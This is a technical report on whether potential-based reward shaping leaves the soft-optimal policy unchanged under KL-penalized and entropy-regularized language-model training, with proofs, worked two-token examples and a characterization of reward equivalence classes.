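# Do step rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged under KL and entropy regularization?

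## The objective and the question

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, some procedure scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network that developers fit to people's choices between pairs of responses. In reasoning training, it often comes from a program that compares the final answer with a known correct one. Either way, a response that may be thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) long gets a single score, with little indication of which tokens contributed to it.

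Developers often add rewards for single tokens or reasoning steps. These can speed up learning, but badly chosen ones change what the model learns to do, because it pursues them as well as the original goal. A 1999 theorem identifies a class of added rewards that never change the best policy (a policy is a rule giving the probability of each next action). The theorem assumes that the learner maximizes only reward. Much language-model training also subtracts a penalty for departing from a fixed reference model or adds a bonus for randomness. The question is whether the same added rewards still leave the best policy unchanged in that case.

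### Writing as a sequence of decisions

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) describe text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of step-by-step choice. The state s is the prompt x together with all tokens written so far. The action a is the next token, which the policy π draws with probability π(a|s). The transition is deterministic and appends the chosen token to the text. Generation stops at a special end token, after which there are no rewards. The discount factor γ equals 1, so later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

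Since a transition only ever appends, each state has exactly one possible history. The process is a tree, with the prompt at its root and a complete response y at the tip of each branch. A policy over tokens therefore fixes a distribution over complete responses by multiplication,

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}),

and any distribution over complete responses arises from some choice of token probabilities. It makes no difference to the best attainable result whether one optimizes over tokens or over whole responses.

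An outcome reward R(x, y) is a score for the complete response. In the token-level process, the last token receives this score and every earlier token receives zero. A step reward is a reward for a single token or reasoning step. The return of a response is the sum of all its rewards, so adding step rewards changes the return unless they sum to zero.

The case for step rewards is older than language models. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) gives the example of a soccer player who is rewarded or punished only after a goal. Because there are many possible positions on the field, learning from such a delayed signal takes a very long time. For text, *Length Value Model* (2026) uses a token-level model of response length and builds a step reward from the change in the model's estimate from one token to the next.

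### The KL penalty and the entropy bonus

For a prompt x, the usual regularized objective is

J(π) = E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses y that π writes. The reference policy π_ref is a fixed model, typically the one from which training starts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the price of departing from π_ref, and a larger β keeps the trained policy closer to it.

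*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for using the penalty to keep the policy near the reference. A reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data, so the penalty guards against errors in the score. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it a policy may collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the penalty splits into one term per token, β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting practice in RLHF, where the reward model's score comes at the end of the completion and the KL penalty applies to every token. *Advantage Matching* (2026) writes its objective for reasoning training in the same form, as summed rewards minus summed log-ratios.

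Each per-token term splits further into two pieces, because subtracting β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) is the same as adding −β log π(a|s) and β log π_ref(a|s). The first piece averages to β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. The second acts as an ordinary step reward that is higher for tokens with higher probability under the reference model. An objective with only the first piece is called entropy-regularized. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) uses such an objective to model human demonstrators, treating their deviations from the best action as random mistakes. The paper defines entropy as a sum over steps, which equals the entropy of the whole response when transitions are deterministic.

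If π_ref is uniform over a vocabulary of N tokens, β log π_ref(a|s) is −β log N for every token. If all responses have the same length, this adds the same constant to every return, so the KL-penalized and entropy-regularized objectives have the same optimum. If lengths vary, the KL-penalized objective subtracts β log N per token, which favors short responses; the entropy-regularized objective does not.

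An implementation can fail to optimize J, the intended objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared four ways of using a sampled KL estimate in training. Subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gives, on average, the correct gradient of the penalty when the model trains on its own fresh samples. Putting the same log-ratio in the loss gives an average gradient of zero, so the penalty has no effect on average. Putting a lower-variance estimate in the loss, as GRPO popularized, gives a biased gradient. When Shah and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, the correct version, with the log-ratio in the reward, produced models that did better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain. A proof about the optimum of J therefore applies to GRPO only as far as GRPO's updates approximate the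 gradient of J.

Some developers drop the penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several works that report better performance at β = 0. If there is also no entropy bonus, training maximizes reward alone, and the 1999 theorem applies directly.

### The theorem of 1999

The theorem is due to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s. Then add to the reward for moving from s to s' the quantity

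F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

This is potential-based shaping. The shaped and original rewards have the same optimal policies for any transitions and any original reward, which is the first half of the theorem.

With γ = 1, the sum of F along a path from s₀ to s_T is Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. The policy does not affect s₀, so if Φ has the same value at every possible ending, shaping adds the same constant to every return from s₀ and does not change their ranking.

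In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) presents the proof using action values. Let Q(s, a) be the best expected return after taking action a in state s. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines Q gives the corresponding equation for the shaped reward. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. The same subtraction works for the value of any fixed policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original.

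Klassen's slides also show what happens without a potential. A cyclist loses 1 for every move along a chain of positions and gains 100 on reaching the goal. With an added bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal, riding one step forward and one step back gives +2 and then −1, a net gain of 1 that the cyclist can repeat forever without reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had met the same problem in a 1998 experiment, in which a simulated bicycle drove in circles of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. A potential that rises by 3 per position toward the goal fixes this, because it also subtracts 3 for the step back, so the round trip loses 2. A language model cannot revisit a state, because its text only grows, but it can collect such bonuses by writing more of whatever earns them.

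The terminal condition requires Φ to take the same value, normally zero, at the end of every complete response. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that in episodes of finite length, the potential of every terminal state must be zero. For text with γ = 1, any common value would do. Suppose Φ is 5 at the end of one particular response and 0 everywhere else. The shaping term still has the right algebraic form, but its only effect is to add 5 to that response's outcome reward.

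Sources differ on whether invariance holds if the potential changes during training. According to *Length Value Model*, the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential updates along with the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* cites a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that invariance holds even with a changing potential. The telescoping sum shows that invariance holds if each state keeps one potential throughout a response, because the intermediate terms then cancel within that response, even if the next response uses different potentials.

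The second half of the theorem states that if a shaping term F is not potential-based, then there exist some transitions and some reward function for which adding F changes the set of optimal policies. A designer who does not know the environment therefore cannot assume that such an F is safe, although it may be harmless in a particular environment. According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, other transformations "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the decision process.

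Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, give a simple example of a harmless term, in which F equals the environment's own reward. Adding F doubles every return, so the best policy stays the best. But F is not potential-based when actions affect the return, because its sum then depends on the path taken. Adding the same F to a different reward function could well change the optimal policy.

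The original proof of this half also assumed that any action might lead from any state to any other, which is far from true of text. The course notes *Reward Shaping* therefore call this half a partial converse. They also trace an earlier version of the first half to Porteus in 1975. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) weakens the assumption, requiring only that wherever two next states are possible, different actions can lead to them. Text meets that requirement because each token leads to its own next state, but the proof is for discounted processes that run forever.

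### The regularized optimum

Nothing so far involves the KL penalty. To see what it changes, one can solve for the policy that maximizes J. Fix a prompt x and define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) over all responses y, so that the probabilities add to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

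R(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Now put this expression for R into J. The terms in log π_ref cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only policy that maximizes J. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) derives the optimum this way, writing β for the inverse of the KL coefficient. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) gives the same formula in physics terms, with reward as negative energy. Z(x) sums over far too many responses to compute in practice, so developers train toward π* instead of calculating it.

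The policy π* is called soft-optimal. A hard-optimal policy maximizes expected reward without regularization, and there may be many. As β shrinks toward zero, π* concentrates on the responses with the highest reward, and as β grows, it approaches π_ref.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z(x):

π*(y|x)/π*(y'|x) = (π_ref(y|x)/π_ref(y'|x)) · exp((R(x, y) − R(x, y'))/β).

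A hard-optimal policy depends only on which response scores highest, whether it wins by 0.01 or by 100. The soft-optimal policy also depends on the size of every gap between scores, including the gaps between responses that are not the best. The 1999 theorem therefore leaves the regularized case open, because it proves that the best action stays the best but not that the second-best action keeps its probability.

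Ng and colleagues name two changes of reward that preserve the hard optimum: multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and adding a potential-based term. The first does not preserve the soft optimum, because doubling every reward has the same effect on π* as halving β. The second needs a separate proof for the soft optimum, using soft Bellman equations, which replace the maximum over actions with a smooth average.

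Papers on language models do not always supply that proof. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds a learned shaping term to a KL-penalized objective. To support the claim that this term leaves the optimal policy unchanged, Chu cites the 1999 theorem and sketches a proof that omits the KL penalty and defines the optimal policy as the one that maximizes cumulative reward. Chu also sets no condition on the potential at the end of a response. With γ = 1, the token-level shaping terms sum to the potential of the complete response minus that of the prompt. The potential of the complete response varies from response to response, so the shaping changes the outcome reward itself. At β = 0.004, the value used in Chu's experiments, even an extra 0.01 of reward for one response multiplies its odds against any other by exp(2.5), or about 12, under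 the optimal policy for the KL-penalized objective.

### A two-token example

These quantities are easy to check by hand in a small example with one prompt, where every response has exactly two tokens, each either A or B. The outcome rewards are R(AA) = ln 6, R(AB) = ln 2 and R(BA) = R(BB) = 0. The reference policy is uniform and β = 1, so each response's soft-optimal probability is exp(R) divided by the sum of exp(R) over the four responses, which is 6 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 10.

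| Response | R | exp(R) | Reference probability | Soft-optimal probability | Soft-optimal probability if R doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | ln 6 ≈ 1.79 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.857 |
| AB | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.095 |
| BA | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.024 |
| BB | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.024 |

The soft-optimal policy generates A as the first token with probability 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. After an A, it generates a second A with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and after a B, A and B are equally likely. The hard-optimal policy always generates AA.

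Under J, always writing AA scores worse than the untrained reference policy. It gets the maximum reward of 1.79, but subtracting the KL penalty of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 leaves about 0.41. The reference policy has an average reward of 0.62 and no penalty. The soft-optimal policy has an average reward of 1.21 and a penalty of 0.30, for a total of about 0.92. This matches β log Z, since Z is 10/4 and ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92.

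The last column of the table shows the effect of the harmless addition of Forbes and colleagues, F = R. The hard-optimal policy still writes AA every time. But the soft-optimal policy's probability of starting with A rises from 0.8 to 0.95, and its probability of writing AB falls by more than half.

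## Proving that potential-based shaping preserves the soft optimum

The subtraction argument from the 1999 proof still works with a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, as long as the action values include the penalty or bonus on later tokens. It shows that potential-based shaping doesn't change the probability the optimal policy gives to any action.

### Soft Bellman equations

Let Q(s, a) be the best regularized return obtainable after choosing token a in state s, not counting the penalty for a itself. Choosing the next token is then a small version of the problem of choosing a whole response, with tokens in place of responses and Q in place of R. The solution has the same form:

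V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β),

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β).

Q itself consists of the immediate reward and the soft value of the next state,

Q(s, a) = E[r(s, a, s') + γV(s')],

where the expectation runs over next states s' (for text there is only one) and V is zero once the response has ended. These are the soft Bellman equations. The ordinary Bellman equation has the maximum of Q over actions where the first line has a logarithm of a sum. The soft value lies between that maximum, which it approaches as β shrinks, and the average of Q under the reference policy, which it approaches as β grows.

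The two-token example, with β = 1 and a reference probability of 0.5 for each token, is easy to solve backwards. After a first token A, a second A earns ln 6 and a second B earns ln 2, so

V(A) = ln(0.5 · 6 + 0.5 · 2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

After a first token B, neither continuation earns anything, so V(B) = ln(0.5 + 0.5) = 0. The first token earns nothing by itself, which leaves Q at ln 4 for A and 0 for B, and

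V(x) = ln(0.5 · 4 + 0.5 · 1) = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92.

This equals β log Z, the maximum of J. The policy is also unchanged. It writes A first with probability 0.5 · 4/2.5 = 0.8, and if it does, it writes a second A with probability 0.5 · 6/4 = 0.75.

### Proof by substitution

Let Q' and V' be the soft values for the shaped reward r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s). They satisfy

Q'(s, a) = E[r(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γV'(s')].

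Moving Φ(s) to the left gives

Q'(s, a) + Φ(s) = E[r(s, a, s') + γ(V'(s') + Φ(s'))].

This is the original equation for Q, except that Q' + Φ stands in the place of Q and V' + Φ in the place of V. It remains to check that V' + Φ is the soft value that goes with Q' + Φ. Adding Φ(s) to every action value in a state multiplies every term of the sum by exp(Φ(s)/β), and the logarithm turns that factor back into Φ(s):

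β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp((Q'(s, a) + Φ(s))/β) = V'(s) + Φ(s).

So Q' + Φ solves the soft Bellman equations for the original reward. If those equations have only one solution, then Q' = Q − Φ and V' = V − Φ. The policy depends only on Q − V, in which Φ cancels, so the probability of every token is unchanged.

Gleave and Toyer give this proof for the entropy-regularized case with a coefficient of 1. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove the theorem for any positive KL coefficient (whose inverse they write as β) and any reference policy that gives every action some probability. They also claim, under separate conditions, that no other kind of shaping preserves the optimum.

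Their proof instead starts by splitting a reward into two parts, r₁ and r₂. If π₁ is the soft-optimal policy for r₁ alone, then maximizing r₁ + r₂ with reference π_ref has the same optimum as maximizing r₂ with reference π₁, and the soft values of the two parts add up. With r₁ = Φ(s) − γΦ(s'), every action in a state has the same value, Φ(s), so departing from the reference gains nothing and π₁ = π_ref. Subtracting r₁ from the original reward leaves the shaped reward, r₂ = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s). Since the reference is still π_ref, the shaped reward has the same optimum as the original.

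Both proofs need the soft Bellman equations to have a unique solution. When γ is below 1, as Adamczyk and colleagues assume throughout, each application of the equations shrinks the largest gap between two candidate solutions, so only one solution can exist. That argument fails for text generation, where γ = 1. But if responses have a maximum length, the equations still determine Q uniquely, starting at the last token and working back to the prompt.

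This backward calculation starts after the end of a response, where V and V' are both zero, so V' = V − Φ can hold there only if Φ is zero, which is the terminal condition. If Φ instead has the same nonzero value c at every ending, then Q' = Q − Φ + c and V' = V − Φ + c, and c also cancels from the policy.

We can check the result in the example by setting Φ(A) = 1 and Φ = 0 everywhere else. Shaping then adds 1 to the reward for choosing A as the first token and subtracts 1 from the reward for whichever token follows it.

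| Choice | Q | Added reward | Q after shaping | Soft-optimal probability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 1.39 | +1 | 1.39 | 0.8 |
| B first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A after A | 1.79 | −1 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| B after A | 0.69 | −1 | −0.31 | 0.25 |
| A or B after B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 each |

V(A) falls from 1.39 to 0.39, and the extra reward of 1 for writing the first A exactly offsets this drop. If the designer added that reward without subtracting it later, the probability of a first A would rise from 0.8 to 0.92.

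### Proof by telescoping

A second proof needs no Bellman equations. For any policy π, optimal or not, the regularized value from state s is

V^π(s) = E[Σ_t γ^t (r_t − β log(π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)))].

Shaping changes the rewards r_t and leaves the log-ratios alone, because these depend only on the two policies. The added rewards telescope as they do without regularization:

E[Σ_t γ^t (γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t))] = γ^T E[Φ(s_T)] − Φ(s).

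The terminal condition makes the first term on the right zero. The remaining term does not depend on the policy, so shaping lowers every policy's regularized value at state s by Φ(s).

This result is stronger than invariance of the optimum, because shaping also preserves the ranking of all policies and the differences between their values. As Adamczyk and colleagues point out, a policy within ε of the optimum for the shaped reward is also within ε of the optimum for the original reward. In the example, the regularized value after a first A is 1.24 for the reference policy, 1.10 for the policy that always writes a second A, and 1.39 for the soft-optimal policy. Shaping with Φ(A) = 1 lowers each value by 1, to 0.24, 0.10 and 0.39.

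For whole responses, J(π) falls short of its maximum by β · KL(π ‖ π*). Shaping leaves this shortfall unchanged for every policy, so if training stops early, the resulting policy is equally far below the maximum under the shaped and original rewards. Training with the two rewards can still stop at different policies, because the optimizer receives different signals during training.

Chu's proof does not address the KL penalty. The telescoping argument covers it, but Chu's claim of invariance still fails because it lacks a terminal condition.

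### Shaping in a maze

Adamczyk and colleagues tested shaping on small mazes adapted from Frozen Lake, a standard grid environment. One task had its goal in the bottom-left corner of the maze and the other in the bottom-right. They solved one task and used its soft value function as the potential to shape the other task's reward. They used a discount factor of 0.99 and a KL coefficient of 1/3 in this report's convention. They then applied the soft Bellman equations repeatedly until the action values stopped changing, and averaged the results over 10 random starting points.

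The shaped task converged in fewer iterations than the unshaped one, and the advantage was larger in larger mazes. Adamczyk and colleagues also moved the wall in 11-by-11 mazes, expecting this to change how much the two tasks had in common. The speed of convergence stayed about the same, and shaping helped every time.

These calculations were given the maze's layout and rewards, so the savings are in computation, not in experience. The identity Q' = Q − Φ explains the savings. Suppose one calculation for the original reward starts from Q₀, and another for the shaped reward starts from Q₀ − Φ. The two differ by exactly Φ at every iteration. Starting the shaped task from random numbers near zero is therefore the same as starting the original task near Φ. Here Φ is the solution of a neighboring task, which is a better first guess than random numbers. Training a language model involves sampling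 and a neural network that generalizes between states, so the equivalence does not establish how fast a model learns with shaping.

### Changing the reference policy

Both proofs hold π_ref fixed. Replacing it changes the problem, but a correction to the reward can undo the change. For any two reference policies π₀ and π₁ that give every token positive probability,

r − β log(π/π₀) = r + β log(π₀/π₁) − β log(π/π₁).

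The left side is the regularized reward for a token with reference π₀. The right side is the regularized reward with reference π₁ plus an extra step reward of β log(π₀/π₁). The two sides are equal for every token and every policy π, so the two problems have the same optimum and the same soft values V. Adamczyk and colleagues state this as a lemma, and the identity proves it.

When π₁ is uniform over N tokens, the β log N in the correction cancels the one in the penalty, so the KL penalty splits into an entropy bonus and a step reward of β log π_ref(a|s). Gleave and Toyer's proof, which covers only entropy explicitly, therefore applies to the KL penalty as well if we treat β log π_ref as part of the original reward and add the shaping term to it.

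*Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) considers a reference policy that is the soft optimum of an earlier reward, with an entropy bonus of the same weight as the KL penalty. In that case, KL-penalized training on a new reward has the same optimum as entropy-regularized training on the sum of the old and new rewards. On this view, the penalty keeps the earlier task in the objective as well as limiting the model's drift.

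Without the correction, changing the reference always changes the optimum. The soft-optimal probability of a response is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β), so two references can share an optimum only if one is a constant multiple of the other. Both sum to 1 over all responses, so the constant must be 1 and the references must be identical.

In the two-token example, suppose the new reference writes A first with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5 and is otherwise unchanged. The soft-optimal probability of a first A drops from 0.8 to 0.2 · 4/(0.2 · 4 + 0.8 · 1) = 0.5. Adding ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92 to the reward for a first A and ln(0.5/0.8) ≈ −0.47 to the reward for a first B restores the probability to 0.8. The second-token rewards need no correction.

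For language models, regularizing toward a trained reference is very different from regularizing toward a uniform one. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) acknowledges that an entropy bonus aids exploration and keeps a policy from becoming deterministic, but calls a uniform policy a less obvious choice of reference when there are many possible actions. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about e^541 different strings of 50 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. With only an entropy bonus and β = 0.05, a single response would have to score about 27 points above the typical string to be as likely as all the other strings together. A trained reference model removes the need for most of that margin because it already gives gibberish almost no probability.

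### Training with an entropy bonus alone

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, compared the two kinds of regularization in practice. They trained Pythia language models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to write summaries for the TL;DR dataset. Some runs used the usual KL penalty, and others used an entropy bonus with no reference policy. They then measured how often GPT-4o-mini rated a model's summary above the dataset's reference summary.

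At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which suits KL-penalized training, the smaller model overoptimized with every entropy coefficient tried, exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of writing better summaries. At 10⁻⁷ the results were reasonably good, but a run without the entropy bonus also won about 50% of comparisons, so the good results can't be attributed to the bonus. Well-behaved KL-penalized runs won 50 to 55%, and the model before reinforcement learning won 30 to 35%.

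The larger model did worse. None of its entropy-only runs beat the starting model, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, while KL-penalized training gave strong results at 10⁻⁶ with the same number of steps. Limiting each policy update much more tightly, by cutting the clipping parameter from 0.2 to as little as 10⁻⁴, did not prevent the failure either.

Çağatan and Akgün also tracked how far the models moved from the reference. With a well-chosen KL coefficient, the divergence rose at first and then leveled off. In the entropy-only runs, it grew almost linearly. The two model sizes ended at nearly the same divergence, but only the larger one collapsed, so distance alone did not determine the outcome. Entropy tended to rise in the runs that overoptimized and fall in the good ones. When the researchers penalized entropy instead of rewarding it, the smaller model performed competitively with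 a coefficient of 10⁻⁶, but the larger one either barely learned or overoptimized again.

By the lemma on changing references, the KL-penalized runs contained a step reward of β log π_ref that the entropy-only runs lacked. The results are consistent with that term providing most of the protection against overoptimization, but they don't test this cleanly, because Çağatan and Akgün divided the entropy term by the length of the response. For a 50-token summary, this makes the bonus about 50 times weaker than the ordinary entropy bonus with the same coefficient. A KL-penalized run with a poorly chosen coefficient also overoptimized, so including a reference did not guarantee protection.

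Dividing by length also breaks the soft Bellman equations as written above, because the weight on each token's entropy now depends on the response's final length. The telescoping proof still applies because the modified bonus depends on the policy and the response but not on the rewards, so potential-based shaping adds the same constant to the objective for every policy.

### Other regularizers

The substitution proof used only one property of the log-sum-exp formula, that adding a constant to every action value adds the same constant to the state value. Many other regularizers share it. Let Ω(p) be any cost that depends on the probabilities p of the actions in a state, and define the regularized state value as

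V(s) = max_p [Σ_a p(a) Q(s, a) − Ω(p)].

Since the probabilities sum to 1, adding c to every Q adds c to the expression in brackets for every p. The maximum therefore rises by c, and the same p attains it. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

If Ω is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction, exactly one p attains the maximum. The maximum is then a smooth function of the action values, and its gradient is the optimal policy. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) reviews this standard result. For the KL penalty, the gradient is the exponential formula for π*.

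Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020) proved invariance for this whole class in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They credit the statement to a 2019 paper by Geist and colleagues, which gave no proof. Two years later, Adamczyk and colleagues believed that nobody had yet derived a shaping result for entropy-regularized learning. The proof by Jeon and colleagues omits the discount factor in front of Φ(s') in places. Without that factor, the shaping terms would not cancel for γ below 1 and the result would be false. Their main calculation includes it, so the theorem holds, and the omission makes no difference for text generation with γ = 1.

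A well-known member of the class is Tsallis entropy. *Bridging the Gap between Newton-Raphson Method and Regularized Policy Iteration* (2023) gives the second-order version, Ω(p) = ½(Σ_a p(a)² − 1), whose optimal policy is given by the sparsemax function. Unlike the exponential formula, sparsemax can give an action a probability of exactly zero. With two actions and a weight of 1, it does so whenever their values differ by 1 or more. In the two-token example, after a first A, the value of a second A is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 higher than that of a B, so the optimal policy never produces AB. Shaping with Φ(A) = 1 lowers both values by 1, so the gap stays at 1.10.

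In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) use the same property to work backwards from a policy to a reward. For any strongly convex and differentiable Ω, they match a policy and any choice of state values with a reward that makes the policy optimal.

The telescoping proof holds even if the regularizer Ω is not convex. There may then be several optimal policies, and shaping preserves all of them. But the regularizer must not depend on the step rewards. If a trainer set β in proportion to the spread of the step rewards, for example, adding a shaping term would change β and therefore the soft optimum.

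## Finding all rewards that share a soft optimum

Potential-based shaping leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged, but other changes to the reward might too. For a fixed environment, reference policy and β, all reward functions with the same soft-optimal policy form a reward equivalence class. If rewards within a class differ only by potential-based shaping, any other added step reward changes the policy, even when the same response is still best.

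The answer comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from observed behavior. Observing the optimal policy isn't enough to identify the reward, because every reward in the same class has the same optimal policy.

### One reward for each choice of state values

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, start from any policy π that gives every action a positive probability and any function v that assigns a number to each state. They prove that exactly one reward function has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value. With a reference policy included, that reward is

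r(s, a) = β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

Their own theorem covers the entropy bonus and has no π_ref. The lemma on changing references supplies the extra term.

No other reward makes π soft-optimal. If π is soft-optimal for a reward r, with soft value v, then the formula for the soft-optimal policy gives Q(s, a) = β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + v(s). Q(s, a) also equals r(s, a) + γE[v(s')]. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for r gives the formula above.

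The harder half is to show that this reward really has the soft value v. Let V be its true soft value, and let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/β be the scaled error. Substituting the formula for r into the soft Bellman equation for V cancels π_ref and leaves

exp(g(s)) = Σ_a π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s')]).

Let m be the smallest value of g in any state. An average of g can't be lower than m, so every term on the right is at least π(a|s) exp(γm), and the whole sum is at least exp(γm). In the state where g equals m, this gives m ≥ γm. Since γ is below 1, m can't be negative. The same argument for the largest value M gives M ≤ γM, so M can't be positive. Therefore g is zero everywhere and V = v. The policy formula then returns π. Cao and colleagues derive the two bounds from Jensen's inequality, but the bounds already follow from the fact that an average lies between the smallest and largest values.

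With γ = 1, as in text generation, the bounds become m ≥ m and M ≤ M, which rule out nothing, and any constant g solves the equation. Cao and colleagues therefore give a separate version for problems of finite length, in which v must equal the known terminal reward at the end. For text, the last token's reward already includes the outcome reward, so the terminal condition now applies to v, which must be zero once the response has ended. Then g is also zero there, and working backwards through the equation shows that it is zero at every earlier token.

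Take two rewards in the same class, r₁ with soft value v₁ and r₂ with soft value v₂. The log-ratios cancel when we subtract one formula from the other:

r₂(s, a) − r₁(s, a) = γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s), where Φ = v₁ − v₂.

So the rewards that share a soft optimum are exactly the potential-based shapings of any one of them. The second half of the 1999 theorem also requires shaping to be potential-based, but only if it must preserve the optimal policy in every possible environment and for every original reward. In the soft case, adding a reward that is not potential-based changes the optimal policy in the given environment, whatever the original reward.

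The theorem also implies that every policy with positive probabilities is soft-optimal for some reward. A language model taken from halfway through training is therefore the exact soft optimum of a class of rewards, though probably not of the reward its developers used.

### Counting the free numbers

Suppose there are n states and k actions in each. A reward function consists of nk numbers, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because those in each state must sum to 1. Cao and colleagues point out that this leaves n free numbers, the values v(s), one for each state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the policy has 49,999 independent probabilities per state, and these together with the one value v(s) per state determine every reward.

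In the two-token example, the model chooses a token in three states: the prompt x, the text A and the text B. The six token rewards determine three independent probabilities, so three numbers remain free. The table shows four reward functions from the class, all with the same soft-optimal policy, which writes A first with probability 0.8.

| Reward | v(x), v(A), v(B) | A first | B first | A after A | B after A | A or B after B |
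|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92, 1.39, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.79 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Early payment | 0.92, 0, 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.41 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Early penalty | 0.92, 5, 0 | −3.61 | 0 | 5.41 | 4.31 | 0 |
| Log-ratio | 0, 0, 0 | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.41 | −0.69 | 0 |

The early-penalty reward subtracts 3.61 for the better first token, A, and adds it back on the next token. The soft-optimal policy stays the same because the higher value of the text A offsets the penalty, even though B has the higher first-token reward.

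Adding up the token rewards of a complete response y makes the intermediate values cancel:

total reward = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + v(x).

The policy therefore determines each response's total reward, up to one constant per prompt. In the table, the first three rewards have the same totals (1.79 for AA, 0.69 for AB and 0 for the other two), and the log-ratio reward's totals are all 0.92 lower. A total can be divided among the tokens in any way without changing the policy.

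The last row is the log-ratio reward, the member of the class with v = 0 everywhere. All states have the same value under this reward, so a policy that looks no further than the next token is soft-optimal. According to Cao and colleagues, many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume that the demonstrator is this short-sighted.

### Rewards that depend on where an action leads

Cao and colleagues consider rewards that depend on the state and the action. A reward can also depend on the next state, which matters if the next state is partly random. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. One reward is 1 in both cases, and another is 2 in the first case and 0 in the second. Both have an expected value of 1, and only the expected value enters the soft Bellman equation, so they have the same soft optimum.

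Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy under an entropy bonus if and only if they differ by potential-based shaping and S'-redistribution. An S'-redistribution is a change that preserves the expected reward for every state and action.

Their proof starts from the action values. The exponential formula gives two sets of action values the same probabilities only if they differ by a constant in each state. Let B(s) be that constant, so that Q₁(s, a) = Q₂(s, a) + B(s). The soft value then also rises by B(s), and the soft Bellman equations give

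E[r₁(s, a, s')] = E[r₂(s, a, s') + B(s) − γB(s')].

The right side is the expected value of r₂ after shaping with Φ = −B. Any remaining difference between the two rewards must average to zero over next states, so it is a redistribution.

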